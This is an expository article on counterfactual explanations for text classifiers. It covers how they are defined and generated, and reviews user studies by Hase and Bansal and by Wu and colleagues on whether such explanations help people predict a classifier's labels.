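# Counterfactual explanations for text classifiers: what users can predict from them and when such predictions fail

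## What a counterfactual explanation is and how its value to users is tested

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. Examples are spam filters and programs that sort film reviews into positive and negative. A counterfactual explanation is an edited version of an input that the classifier labels differently, shown to the user beside the original. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) illustrates this with the review "I liked the movie", which is labelled positive. When "liked" is replaced with "hated", the label becomes negative. The user can conclude from the pair that changing the verb changed the label.

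Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explanations of this form for automated decisions about people. In their example, a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have been enough. The explanation does not disclose the inner workings of the lender's model, which may have millions of parameters that no layperson could follow. Wachter and colleagues wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it, or change something to get a better result next time. They did not claim that the applicant could then predict the lender's decision about her neighbour. Later researchers ask users for that kind of prediction, because a person who understands a classifier should be able to predict what it will do with a new text. Researchers disagree about whether counterfactual explanations give people this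 ability, partly because they disagree about what counts as a counterfactual and what counts as a fair test.

### Labels, margins and the decision boundary

A text classifier usually computes a probability for each class and outputs the class with the highest one as its label. Suppose one review gets 0.93 for positive and 0.07 for negative, and another gets 0.52 and 0.48. Both are labeled "positive", so a user who sees only the labels cannot tell that the second result was much closer. The gap between the two highest probabilities is called the margin. It is 0.86 for the first review and only 0.04 for the second, so a slight edit to the second could change its label.

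The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the classifier switches labels. With two classes, it lies where the classifier gives each class a probability of 0.5. A counterfactual explanation pairs a text on one side of the boundary with a text on the other.

### The closest text with a different label

Plenty of texts get a different label from "I liked the movie", including most of the hostile reviews ever written. Only an edit that stays near the original isolates what the label depended on. Write $f(x)$ for the label that the classifier gives to text $x$, and $d(x, z)$ for the distance between two texts. The standard definition of the counterfactual $x'$ is then

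$$x' = \arg\min_{z}\ d(x, z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(z) \neq f(x)$$

The counterfactual is the text closest to the original among all texts that the classifier labels differently. The condition on $f$ is called validity, and it requires the edit to change the classifier's label. An edit that does not change the label does not explain the classifier's decision, even if it reads well. Minimality means keeping the distance $d$ as small as possible. An edit that changes six words when one would have been enough is still valid, but the user cannot tell which of the six mattered.

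With more than two classes, someone also has to choose the target label. Gilo and Markovitch (2024), in *A General Search-Based Framework for Generating Textual Counterfactual Explanations*, add a confidence threshold that the probability of the target class must exceed. They mostly use 0.5, which with two classes allows texts that are barely across the boundary. A higher threshold would push the counterfactual further past it.

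Everything now hangs on the choice of $d$, and this is awkward even for a table of numbers. Wachter and colleagues find their counterfactuals by solving

$$\arg\min_{x'}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

where $f$ returns a score and $y'$ is the score they want. The squared term penalises missing the target, and $d$ penalises straying from the original. The program solves for $x'$, raises $\lambda$ so that a miss costs more, and repeats until the score is near enough to $y'$.

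Wachter and colleagues tried this on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. They asked what changes would bring each student's predicted grade to the average. For a student with a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48, using plain squared distance led the program to set race, a variable coded only as 0 or 1, to 0.9. They then fixed race at each permitted value in turn and kept the closer solution, but this required a grade average of −1.6, which nobody can have. Grade averages span a much narrower range of numbers than exam scores, so even an absurd change in grade average adds little to the squared distance. When they instead divided the change in each variable by that variable's typical spread (its median absolute deviation) and added up the results, they got a completely different explanation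 for the same network and student, in which the grade average stayed at 3.7 and the exam score fell to 32.4.

Both problems are worse for text. A sentence has no columns whose spread can be measured. Each word resembles the race variable, because there is no readable midpoint between "liked" and "hated", so a program cannot move gradually from one to the other. Reasonable measures of distance also disagree. Gilo and Markovitch use three: the number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions relative to the length of the text; the difference between the two texts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent meaning; and the number of changes to the grammatical tree. Replacing "liked" with "hated" takes one substitution and doesn't change the grammar, but it reverses the meaning.

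*Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations in Financial Text Classification* (Dobiczek, Altmeyer and Liem, 2025) compared three generators on sentences from the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee. The generator with the smallest edit distance had the largest average embedding distance, so which generator makes the most minimal edits depends on the measure. However, the embedding averages ranged only from 20.3 to 22.0, with standard deviations near 4, so I would not rely on their order.

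Closeness is also not enough, because the nearest text that gets a different label may be gibberish. Wachter and colleagues observed that tiny changes that flip an image's label tend to produce pictures unlike any real photograph. Text researchers therefore usually require plausibility as well, and often measure it by how probable the wording is under a language model such as GPT-2.

### How programs produce counterfactual texts

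One family of methods searches over word substitutions. HotFlip, which McAleese and Keane adapted from research on attacking classifiers, uses the classifier's gradients to estimate how much each possible replacement word would move the output, then tries combinations of the most promising replacements until the label changes. It does not check whether the result is natural English. CLOSS narrows the candidates to words to which a language model assigns high probability in that position. Gilo and Markovitch's program, TCE-SEARCH, needs no access to gradients. It starts with a fallback, the nearest training text that already has the target label, and then tries replacing, inserting and deleting words in the original. It ranks each candidate by a weighted sum of its distance from the original and its shortfall from the required probability. The first run counts only the shortfall, and each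 later run halves the shortfall's weight to favor edits that stay closer to the original. Given the review "this beautifully animated epic is never dull", the program produced a version ending in "never entertaining".

Other methods blank out part of the text and have a language model fill the gap. RELITC, one of the generators that Dobiczek and colleagues tested, selects the gaps using feature attribution, which scores each word's influence on the classifier's output. A language model then fills the gaps one at a time, conditioned on the target label. With five attempts per sentence, RELITC reached the target label for 74% of the Federal Reserve sentences, compared with 34% for Polyjuice, a fine-tuned GPT-2 that rewrites sentences. Central bank employees who read a few of the results complained that RELITC put technical terms in the wrong places, sometimes contradicting the rest of the sentence.

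The simplest approach is to ask a general-purpose language model for a minimal edit that changes the label. The edits read well but often leave the label unchanged. When McAleese and Keane prompted GPT-4-Turbo using a method called FIZLE, 88% of its edits changed a film-review classifier's label. On a task where the classifier judges whether a sentence answers a question, 42% did, compared with 99% for CLOSS. The obvious remedy is to check each edit against the classifier and try again, as *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) does with a method called iFlip. A language model proposes an edit and the classifier labels it. If the label has not changed, the language model receives feedback, such as the classifier's confidence or a list of influential words, and revises the edit. The loop stops at the first success because further revision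 sometimes makes a valid edit invalid.

Most of iFlip's gain seems to come from checking and retrying. With the small model OLMo2-7B and a classifier of news topics, single-attempt prompting flipped 31% of labels. Retrying without feedback flipped 74%, and the best type of feedback raised this to 80%. However, the edits were less minimal, since the edited texts were less similar to the originals than those from single attempts. On the harder task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, about a third of the edits to the premise still failed with the best feedback for that model.

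A flipped label can also be uninformative. Dobiczek and colleagues point out that a generator with no link to the classifier may write plausible texts that change the label without adding to anyone's knowledge of that classifier. For example, a language model asked for a negative version of a glowing review will write something that almost any sentiment classifier would label negative.

### Two uses of the word "counterfactual"

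Researchers use "counterfactual" both for the edited text that they show as an explanation and for the edited text that they quiz people on. A single experiment can contain both. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, give an example in which all three texts concern one film:

| Role | Text | Classifier's label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original review | "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events." | positive |
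| Counterfactual explanation | "A sappy film, simple in link but unique with human events." | negative |
| Edited test input | "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events." | negative (hidden from the user) |

The user sees the explanation with its label and has to predict the label of the edited test input. Both edits replace "bittersweet" and "rich", but with different words, and each also changes a word that the other doesn't. Hase and Bansal say it is hard to tell whether the two edited sentences are similar in the ways that affect the classifier's output.

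Edited inputs can be used to test any kind of explanation. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), for instance, the explanations are a language model's written reasons for its answers, and "counterfactual" refers only to the new questions on which people must predict the model's answers. A paper with "counterfactual" in its title may therefore contain no counterfactual explanations.

### Forecasting as a test of understanding

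Simulatability is how accurately people can predict a model's outputs. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, set out two tasks that measure it. In forward simulation, a person receives an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person receives an input, the model's output and an explanation, and says what to change in the input to get a different output. Doshi-Velez and Kim allowed for "related variants", and Hase and Bansal adopted one in which the researchers edit the input and the participant predicts the model's label for the edited input. They chose it because predictions are easier to collect than creative edits. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses Hase and Bansal's definition of counterfactual simulation, while *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*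 (2024) keeps the original.

The two versions measure slightly different things. A participant who is free to edit can replace the whole review with an insult and succeed without knowing anything about the classifier. Participants can't do this when the researchers choose the edit, but the result then depends on which edits the researchers choose.

In forward simulation, a counterfactual explanation can reveal the answer. If there are only two labels and the explanation for a review is an edited version labeled "negative", the review itself must be positive. Hase and Bansal avoid this by explaining one set of texts and testing people on another. In their counterfactual test, people see the original text's label from the start and predict only the label of the edited text.

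A raw score on either task is hard to interpret without a baseline. Hase and Bansal's participants, undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics, made forecasts first without explanations and then for the same items with them. The researchers measured an explanation's value by the change in accuracy. Across text and tables together, accuracy in the first round of the counterfactual test was already about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. If the researchers had run only the second round, a score of 65% would have looked like evidence that the explanations worked, even though it was only about two points above the first-round accuracy. One weakness of this design is that participants see the same items twice, which might improve their accuracy a little even without explanations.

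The share of edits that change the label matters for the same reason. If nine in ten edits left the label unchanged, a participant who always answered "same as before" would score 90%. Hase and Bansal chose their edits so that half changed the label, and they required an answer to every item. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* instead scores only the items for which the explanation implies some answer, so an explanation that leaves most inputs uncovered can still get a high score.

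Participants also have to forecast the classifier's label, which may differ from the gold label, the one human annotators consider correct. Hase and Bansal's review classifier agreed with the gold label on about 81% of its test data. On an ordinary sample of reviews, someone who judged every review correctly would therefore forecast the classifier with about 81% accuracy without having learned anything about it. Hase and Bansal prevented this by using equal numbers of correctly and incorrectly classified reviews within each label, which lowers that strategy's accuracy to 50%. An edited test input often has no gold label, but people can still answer with their own reading of the text. The round without explanations measures how accurate such answers are.

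One of the reviews in the experiment reads "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two." Most people would call it negative, but the classifier labelled it positive, so a user who predicted "negative" would be wrong. An explanation could help users with reviews like this one, whereas few people need help to predict that the classifier will label "I hated the movie" negative.

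## The case that counterfactuals show users what they would not have guessed

Supporters of counterfactual explanations argue that a well-chosen pair of original and edited texts reveals unexpected labels, such as the positive label for the review containing "pretty much sucks", better than a list of influential words does. The pair answers the question people tend to ask, and it shows what the classifier actually did. In one experiment that gives this argument some support, people with experience of explanation methods studied a classifier's behaviour around a text, then predicted its labels for selected edits little better than chance.

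### Why this label rather than another

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviewed research in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. One of its main findings is that people ask why an event P happened instead of some other event Q, rather than simply why P happened. Philosophers call P the fact and Q the foil.

People often leave the foil unstated when they ask why something happened, although the right answer depends on it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) illustrates this with the sentence "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty." That is a good answer if the alternative was drinking nothing, but a bad one if the alternative was tea, because thirst would also have been a reason to drink tea. Someone asking why Elmo didn't drink tea needs to know that he hates it.

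The philosopher Peter Lipton proposed a condition on good answers to questions of the form "Why P rather than Q?", and *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) adopts it for AI. The answer must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. Thirst, for example, doesn't explain why someone chose another drink rather than tea, because thirst is also a reason to drink tea.

A counterfactual explanation fits this pattern closely. The classifier's label is the fact, the other label is the foil, and the edit is the difference. *Explainable AI* (2017) draws on Lipton's work to argue that a contrastive question is often easier to answer than a request for all the causes, because the answer needs only the difference between two cases.

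The theory also gives some support to minimal edits. *Contrastive Explanation* observes that people are more likely to ask why a bird is a crow rather than a magpie than why it is a crow rather than an emu. They compare things that are already alike, so a review with one word changed is a more natural comparison than an unrelated review. Miller adds that people rarely want every cause of an event. They pick one or two from a list that may be endless, and an edit that replaces a single word gives them about that many.

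Not all philosophers accept the theory. David-Hillel Ruben doubts that causal explanations are always contrastive, and he argues that older theories could account for them even if they were. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports these objections but still recommends contrastive explanations for AI, partly because explaining one case is simpler than explaining a whole model.

That advantage does not carry over easily to forecasting, because a forecast concerns a text other than the one explained. Miller reviews social science on which explanations people ask for, give and accept. This research gives good reason to use the format, but a user can be fully satisfied with an explanation and still be no better at predicting the next label.

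### Recorded outputs and estimated scores

The usual alternative to counterfactuals is feature attribution. LIME and SHAP, two popular attribution methods, hide some of the words in a text, run the classifier on the rest, and estimate each word's influence from how the output changes. SHAP's score for a word reflects the average effect of hiding it. But users don't normally write sentences with words blanked out, and a classifier may handle such sentences differently from natural ones.

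A counterfactual explanation gives the labels that the classifier returned for the original text and an edited version, so neither label has to be estimated. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) notes that critics often accuse methods applied after training of producing false explanations. The most direct form of that criticism doesn't apply here, because the classifier did return those labels, though a user can still draw a false conclusion from them.

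*Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) shows how far a score and a recorded output can diverge. Its classifier decides whether two questions from the Quora Question Pairs dataset are duplicates. It labels "How can I help a friend experiencing serious depression?" and "How do I help a friend who is in depression?" as duplicates with 98.2% confidence. Wu and colleagues then edit the second question.

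| Edit to the second question | SHAP score of the replaced words | Classifier's label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "friend" becomes "woman" | low | not duplicate |
| "in depression" becomes "suicidal" | high | duplicate |
| "help" becomes "find" | low | duplicate |

A user who saw only the scores would probably conclude that "friend" hardly mattered and "depression" mattered a lot. The first two edits contradict both conclusions. The first edit is especially surprising because the original margin was about 0.96, so the classifier was far from undecided.

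The low score for "friend" may accurately estimate what happens when the word is removed, but it doesn't tell the user what happens when another word replaces it. She needs to know that to predict the classifier's output for an edited question. Wu and colleagues add that even a perfect score may be too abstract to mean much to a user without an example. A low score for "help" sounds harmless until the user learns that the classifier equates finding a depressed friend with helping one.

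The change to "woman" is harder to judge. A question about a woman arguably isn't a duplicate of a question about a friend, so the new label could be correct. But it is odd that the same classifier's label doesn't change with the differences introduced by "suicidal" and "find".

### How the surprising edits were selected

Any text can be edited in a huge number of ways, and Wu and colleagues accept that a long list of edits would overwhelm people. They propose showing the SHAP scores as a summary, along with a few edits whose effects a user would not expect from the scores. Their generator, Polyjuice, writes the candidate edits, and the classifier labels each one.

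Some of the edits they select, such as "suicidal", are surprising because they leave the label unchanged. These are not counterfactual explanations in the strict sense, which requires the label to change.

The selection rule compares two quantities for each word $t$ in the original text $x$. The expected effect of editing the word is its SHAP score, $s(t)$. The observed effect is

$$D(t) = \frac{1}{|G_t| + 1}\left( s(t) + \sum_{\hat{x} \in G_t} \frac{|f_p(x) - f_p(\hat{x})|}{|e(\hat{x})|} \right)$$

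Here $G_t$ is the set of edited texts in which $t$ has changed, $f_p$ is the classifier's predicted probability, and $e(\hat{x})$ is the set of words that the edit $\hat{x}$ changes. Dividing by the size of $e(\hat{x})$ splits the effect equally among those words, so "depression" is credited with half of it when "suicidal" replaces "in depression". The extra $s(t)$ in the brackets works like one more edit with exactly the expected effect, which keeps a single unusual result from dominating the average.

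Suppose a word has a score of 0.02, and three edits that change only that word move the probability by 0.90, 0.80 and 0.10. The observed effect is (0.02 + 1.80) / 4, or about 0.46, 0.44 more than expected. In the real example, "depression" has a score of 0.276. If two edits each replace two words and move the probability by 0.02, the observed effect is about 0.10, 0.18 less than expected.

The program picks the word whose observed effect most exceeds its score and the word whose observed effect falls furthest below it. It then takes the most extreme edit for each. For the first word, this is the edit with the largest value of

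$$|f_p(x) - f_p(\hat{x})| - \sum_{u \in e(\hat{x})} s(u)$$

which is the change in probability minus the combined scores of all the edited words. The replacement of "friend" with "woman" is the kind of edit that this favours.

The rule assumes that users expect any replacement for a word to have an effect equal to the word's SHAP score, but that score describes the effect of hiding the word. Someone who kept that distinction in mind might not be surprised that "woman" has a different effect from a blank. Most users probably overlook the distinction, which is a reason to show them examples.

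### What the participants forecast

Wu and colleagues recruited 13 graduate students who had experience with model explanation. In each round, a participant saw a pair of questions, the classifier's output and the SHAP scores. Before the test, the participant could then write up to ten edits and see the classifier's output for each. Participants wrote six edits on average.

The participant then predicted the classifier's label for six edited test inputs, shown in random order. Two were random Polyjuice edits. Two came from a pair of other graduate students, who had access to the classifier and were told to write edits that would be surprising given the SHAP scores. The last two were Polyjuice edits chosen by the selection rule, a condition Wu and colleagues call Polyjuice-surprise.

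They counted a high error rate among users as a success. Seeing how the classifier labels an edit gives new information to a user who predicted the label wrongly, but adds nothing for one who already knew it.

The participants were wrong 45% of the time on the Polyjuice-surprise edits, give or take 6 points. Random guessing between two labels would be wrong 50% of the time, so these experienced participants may have done no better than chance. Error rates were lower in the other two conditions, which appear only on a chart without printed values. Wu and colleagues say the rate for the expert-written edits was also high, but those edits took far more effort. The two students needed one and a half to two hours to write edits for 20 original examples.

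The participants' own edits suggest why they missed so much. In 84% of these edits, they changed a word whose SHAP score was in the top 15%, so they learned little about the remaining words and could easily mispredict the effect of changing one. The scores may have narrowed their attention, but the experiment had no group that worked without scores to test this. High-scoring words often carry the meaning of a question, and people might have started with those anyway.

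Participants also made mistakes about words they had already tried replacing. One participant replaced "help" with "play with" in the depression question and saw the label change to "not duplicate". When the test replaced "help" with "find", the participant expected the same result, but the label stayed "duplicate".

Wu and colleagues checked whether forecasters failed simply because the edits were nonsense. All the test edits were close to the originals, with a word-level edit distance of about 0.2, or roughly two changed words in a ten-word question. The Polyjuice-surprise edits were the closest, both by this measure and by changes to the grammatical tree. An independent rater judged that 95% of them were probably written by a native speaker, compared with 85% of the expert-written edits. The experts had sometimes written ungrammatical or meaningless sentences when trying to find surprises.

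This is a good answer to the charge that the edits are nonsense, but it does not establish that they make good explanations. Liedeker et al. (2026) note that researchers often use closeness and the number of changes as proxies for a counterfactual's quality, and usually run human studies separately. It is therefore largely unclear whether the automatic measures agree with human judgements.

### Surprising a user and teaching one

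The participants predicted the classifier's labels for the test edits before seeing those labels, so the 45% error rate measures what they did not yet know. Wu and colleagues conclude that showing users the edits would give them information they often miss. This must be right for those particular edits, because a user who expects "duplicate" and then sees that the classifier's label was "not duplicate" has learned something true.

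Wu and colleagues did not test the larger claim that seeing these explanations helps a user predict how the classifier will label other edits. That would have required a controlled comparison in which only some participants saw the explanations and their labels, and all participants then predicted the labels for new edits.

The rule for choosing the edits also limits what the error rate can show. It selects edits whose effects contradict the scores, so a high error rate is partly a product of the rule. If users could correctly predict a classifier's response to 90 of every 100 edits, a test drawn from the other ten could make them fail badly even though they understood the classifier well. The error rate on randomly chosen Polyjuice edits would better measure how much users were missing in general, but it is one of the two rates without a printed value.

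Learning about exceptions can even make users' predictions worse. Suppose the same users see several surprising edits and become more suspicious. They now get five of the ten difficult edits right, but they wrongly expect a new label on 15 of the easy ones. Their accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, although everything they saw was true. This experiment doesn't show whether real users would react this way or learn to make better distinctions.

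The selection rule makes the 45% look less bad in one respect. A participant who relied entirely on the scores would expect the label to change whenever an edit touched a high-scoring word and to stay the same otherwise. That strategy would fail on every selected edit that behaved like "woman" and "suicidal". The participants were right more than half the time, so they must have been using something besides the scores, perhaps their own reading of the questions or what they had learned from their own edits.

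Those self-written edits are a problem for the optimistic view. Participants saw the classifier's real label for each one, so they had already seen about six checked examples close to the original text, yet they still could not reliably predict the labels of the selected edits. A defender could plausibly reply that participants had mostly tried the obvious words and that a program would have chosen more revealing examples, but then the benefit depends on which examples the program selects. Wu and colleagues also did not test participants before they wrote their edits, so we don't know how much worse they would have done without them.

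The selection rule also fits poorly with the theory of contrastive explanation. According to *Contrastive Explanation*, people ask "why P rather than Q?" when an event surprises them, and a good answer should remove the surprise, whereas the rule selects edits that create it. A user who learns that "woman" changes the label will want to know why. The classifier might require the same noun in both questions, treat "friend" as a special case, or react to "woman" in particular. The pair is compatible with all three explanations, and each leads to different predictions for "colleague" or "man".

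Another example from Wu and colleagues shows what it takes to turn a surprise into a usable rule. They examined a classifier that decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). The first sentence was "A woman is holding a baby by a window" and the second was "This woman is looking out the window", which the classifier correctly labeled neutral. When they changed the second sentence to "This woman isn't looking out the window", the label became "contradiction". When they used "is not" instead of "isn't", the label stayed neutral.

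Anyone who saw that pair might conclude that the classifier reacts to the contraction. Wu and colleagues checked by negating the second sentence in a larger set of examples, drawn from 895 that the classifier had correctly labelled neutral. "Not" and "n't" changed the label to "contradiction" about equally often, in roughly 43% of cases. A third edit, "No woman is looking out the window", had also produced a contradiction, and this effect did hold more widely. Replacing a word such as "the" or "a" with "no" changed the label in 92.8% of cases. Some of those changes may have been correct, but many were not.

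Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern with numbers. Given "A boy and a girl gaze in a clothing store window", the classifier predicted that two kids were looking in a store window, and its prediction stayed the same when "two" became "three". Across many examples in which the second sentence followed from the first, replacing one number with another changed the label only 64.7% of the time. When the first sentence did not state the number, the figure dropped to 30.2%. They concluded that the classifier doesn't really count. A user could use that conclusion to predict, for instance, that the classifier will miss a changed number when the first sentence lists people without counting them. But she could not have learned how often to expect this from the example about the children alone, and participants in the forecasting experiment saw only a handful of edits around each example.

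## The case that explanations rarely improve users' forecasts on text

Hase and Bansal (2020) compared people's forecasts on text with and without explanations, a comparison the later Polyjuice experiment did not make. They tested five kinds of explanation, including a counterfactual one, and none clearly improved the forecasts. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2022), Arora, Pruthi and colleagues let participants rewrite a text and watch the classifier's output change, but explanations still did not improve forecasts. Both results are stronger evidence against explanations in general than against counterfactuals in particular, because only a minority of Hase and Bansal's participants saw counterfactual explanations and Arora and colleagues showed none.

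### Forecasting the same items twice

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates in person. They dropped two who did poorly on a screening test and one who finished implausibly fast. Ten participants took a second test with new data and a new kind of explanation. That gave 39 user tests and 2,166 responses.

Each test used one kind of explanation and one dataset. Some participants forecast how a recurrent neural network with a 2016 design would label the sentiment of film reviews. Others saw tabular records of individual people and forecast whether a second neural network would predict that each person earned more than $50,000 a year.

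For forward simulation, participants studied 16 examples with the classifier's labels and then forecast its labels for up to 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and forecast the labels for the same new inputs again. They could not consult the examples while forecasting, and some reported trouble remembering what they had learned.

Memory mattered much less in counterfactual simulation, so forgetting cannot explain a poor result there. Participants could see the original text's gold label and the classifier's label for it, and in the second round they could also see an explanation of the classifier's label.

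Participants knew from the screening test that the items were balanced, with half of the originals misclassified and half of the edits changing the label. This overrepresents cases where people's own reading misleads them, so the scores do not estimate how often a user would correctly predict the classifier's output on an ordinary review.

A program generated the edited test inputs. For each review, it drew 10,000 random edits by replacing words with their neighbours in GloVe, a set of word embeddings in which words used in similar contexts lie close together. It replaced only nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and prepositions, and at most five words where possible. It then randomly picked one edit that received the label the experimenters needed, either the same as the original's or the opposite. The edited version of the "pretty much sucks" review, for example, reads "Mostly just bothers,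 but looks a funny moment or two." Hase and Bansal concede that no real review would use such wording. They kept these inputs because a classifier will still respond to them somehow, and they wanted to assess all of its possible behaviour.

### Their counterfactual explanation

One of the five methods, which Hase and Bansal call Decision Boundary, comes close to a counterfactual explanation in the standard sense. It also starts by drawing 10,000 random edits $\tilde{x}_i$ of the original text $x$. It discards every edit that leaves the label unchanged and keeps the nearest of the rest:

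$$x' = \arg\min_{\tilde{x}_i:\ f(\tilde{x}_i) \neq f(x)} d(x, \tilde{x}_i), \qquad d(x, \tilde{x}) = \sum_j \mathbb{1}(x_j \neq \tilde{x}_j) + \lVert h(x) - h(\tilde{x}) \rVert_2^2$$

The sum counts the replaced words. The function $h$ gives the classifier's internal representation of a text, and the squared distance between two representations is small enough that it only breaks ties between edits that replace the same number of words.

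The program then builds a path from the original to the counterfactual, one replacement at a time. At each step it picks the remaining replacement that changes the evidence margin least. The evidence margin is the classifier's score for "positive" minus its score for "negative". Unlike the margin between probabilities, it has a sign, and it falls below zero when the label turns negative. Suppose a positive review has an evidence margin of 2.0, and three replacements lower it by 0.1, 0.6 and 1.5 in any order. The program makes the smallest change first, so the user sees 2.0, 1.9, 1.3 and −0.2, and the replacement that lowers the margin most comes last.

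The path of intermediate texts helps the user tell which of several replaced words mattered. Participants saw the original, the intermediate texts and the evidence margin at each step. If the path had more than four steps, they saw only the last four.

The edit is always valid, because the classifier labelled it, but it may not be minimal. The program picks the nearest text among 10,000 random ones, so it could easily miss a single replacement that would have been enough. The procedure also doesn't check that the result is good English.

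LIME listed five influential words with their weights. Anchor gave a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the label would very probably stay the same. A Composite condition combined several explanations, including the last step of the Decision Boundary path.

Unlike the other methods, the Prototype method is itself a classifier. It stores 40 representative points for each sentiment label and gives a new review the label of the closest point. Its explanation shows the most similar stored example and any words that contributed strongly to the match. Its accuracy is 80.6%, close to the ordinary review classifier's 80.9%. But participants who learned to forecast it were forecasting a classifier built to be explained in this way.

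### Small changes and wide intervals

Users' first-round accuracy was about 63% both on text and in counterfactual simulation. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, once users had explanations. The figure after each ± sign is half the width of the 95% confidence interval.

| Explanation | Text, both kinds of simulation | Counterfactual simulation, text and tables |
| --- | --- | --- |
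| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | +5.25 ± 10.59 |
| Anchor | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +5.66 ± 7.91 |
| Prototype | +3.68 ± 9.67 | +9.53 ± 8.55 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | +2.48 ± 11.62 |
| Composite | +3.80 ± 11.09 | +7.36 ± 9.38 |

Neither column shows whether counterfactual explanations help people forecast how a text classifier will respond to an edit, because the text column includes results from forward simulation and the counterfactual column includes results on income records. Hase and Bansal do not report each method's results for counterfactual simulation on text alone.

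The published averages don't show whether Decision Boundary explanations helped or hurt counterfactual simulation with text. Suppose the Decision Boundary responses divide about equally among the four combinations of data type and test. A gain of 4 points on counterfactual simulation with text and a loss of 8 points on forward simulation with text would roughly fit the averages, given suitable results on tabular data. A loss of 4 points on the first and no change on the second would fit about as well. So the −1.93 is not evidence that seeing a counterfactual made people worse at counterfactual simulation with text.

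The intervals are also too wide to rule out a useful effect. For Decision Boundary, they run from about −15 to +11 points on text and from −9 to +14 in counterfactual simulation. Both allow a rise from 63% to 73%, which would matter a great deal to somebody who has to predict a classifier's output. The intervals are wide because few people took each version of the test. Each participant answered at most 64 items across the two kinds of simulation, so the 230 Decision Boundary responses on text could have come from as few as four people. Hase and Bansal advise caution for this reason.

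Prototype is the only method in the table with a statistically significant gain, in counterfactual simulation (p = .032), but I would not rely much on that result. Hase and Bansal report 20 comparisons, covering five methods in four overlapping groupings of the data. If no explanation had any effect, about one of the 20 would still pass the 5% threshold on average. Two passed, this one and LIME on tabular data, which had a gain of 11.25 points (p = .014). The interval for Prototype also overlaps heavily with the one for Decision Boundary, so the experiment does not establish that similar examples work better than counterfactuals.

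The results do undermine the assumption that explanations obviously help. If any of these methods had made the text classifier transparent enough to raise users' accuracy from 63% to 90%, even four or five people per condition would have been enough to detect the improvement.

### Why one true counterfactual did not help

One of the failures Hase and Bansal examine closely is an item about a "bittersweet" film. The edited test input calls the film "teary" and "vibrant with devoid events", and the correct forecast was "negative". Users who saw explanations gave 7 correct answers out of 13, and no explanation method improved on their first-round accuracy.

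Participants in the Decision Boundary condition saw the negative "sappy" version, which also replaces "form" with "link" and "rich" with "unique". Both edits remove "bittersweet" and "rich". If the positive label depended on those two words, the test input should also be classified as negative, which happens to be correct.

But other readings fit the displayed pair equally well. Unlike "teary", "sappy" is an insult, and the insult may have changed the label. Or the classifier may have reacted to "unique" or "link". On either reading, the participant has no reason to expect a new label for the test input. The test input also replaces "human" with "devoid", which sounds negative, and the displayed edit gives no information about that word. The evidence margins along the path could have shown which of the three displayed replacements changed the output most, but not what effect "teary", "vibrant"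 or "devoid" would have.

Every Decision Boundary explanation contains an edit that changes the label, whether or not the test edit does, so seeing that change did not help users predict the test edit's effect either.

The other explanations did no better on this item. Anchor gave the single word "bittersweet" as its condition for a positive label, but that rule does not cover a text from which the word has been removed. LIME was misleading. It listed five words, including all three that the test edit replaced, but gave each a weight below 0.04, against a baseline of 0.91 in favour of "positive". Anyone who took those weights at face value would have expected the label to stay positive.

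LIME worked better on the review containing the phrase "pretty much sucks". It listed "funny" and "moment" as positive words and "sucks" as the notable negative one. The edit kept both positive words and replaced "sucks" with "bothers", so the label seemed likely to stay positive, and it did. Correct answers in the LIME and Prototype conditions combined rose from 3 of 6 to 5 of 6. This gain of two answers illustrates how an explanation can help, but it is not evidence that explanations usually do.

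Hase and Bansal conclude from these cases that a good explanation must separate what is necessary for a label from what is sufficient, and show which features of the example carry over to new inputs. Their counterfactual left participants to work out which features carry over.

### Ratings did not track accuracy

Participants also rated explanations as they viewed them, from 1 to 7, on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" On text, LIME had the highest average rating, 4.78, and Decision Boundary had the lowest, 3.85, just below Anchor.

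If people can tell a helpful explanation from an unhelpful one, they should forecast more accurately on the items whose explanations they rate highly. Hase and Bansal tested this with 640 text responses from the counterfactual test and found no clear relationship. An increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. The result for tabular data was nearly the same. When they adjusted for some people giving higher ratings than others, the interval for text was −3.9 to +12.2 points for a rating one standard deviation above a person's average.

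These intervals are compatible with a modest link between how users rate explanations and how well they forecast, and Hase and Bansal say they have not ruled one out. But evaluating counterfactuals by asking users whether they feel informed assumes such a link, and the experiment gives no reason to rely on it. Participants also rated the Composite explanations among the best on both kinds of data, yet the effect of these explanations on forecasts was no clearer than that of most single methods.

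### Letting people edit the text themselves

Arora and colleagues suspected that forecasting a label after a few examples is too hard, and that participants might learn something about a classifier without learning enough to forecast its labels. So they let participants edit a text and see the classifier's output update within seconds, and they added a second task, which was to lower the classifier's confidence in its original label.

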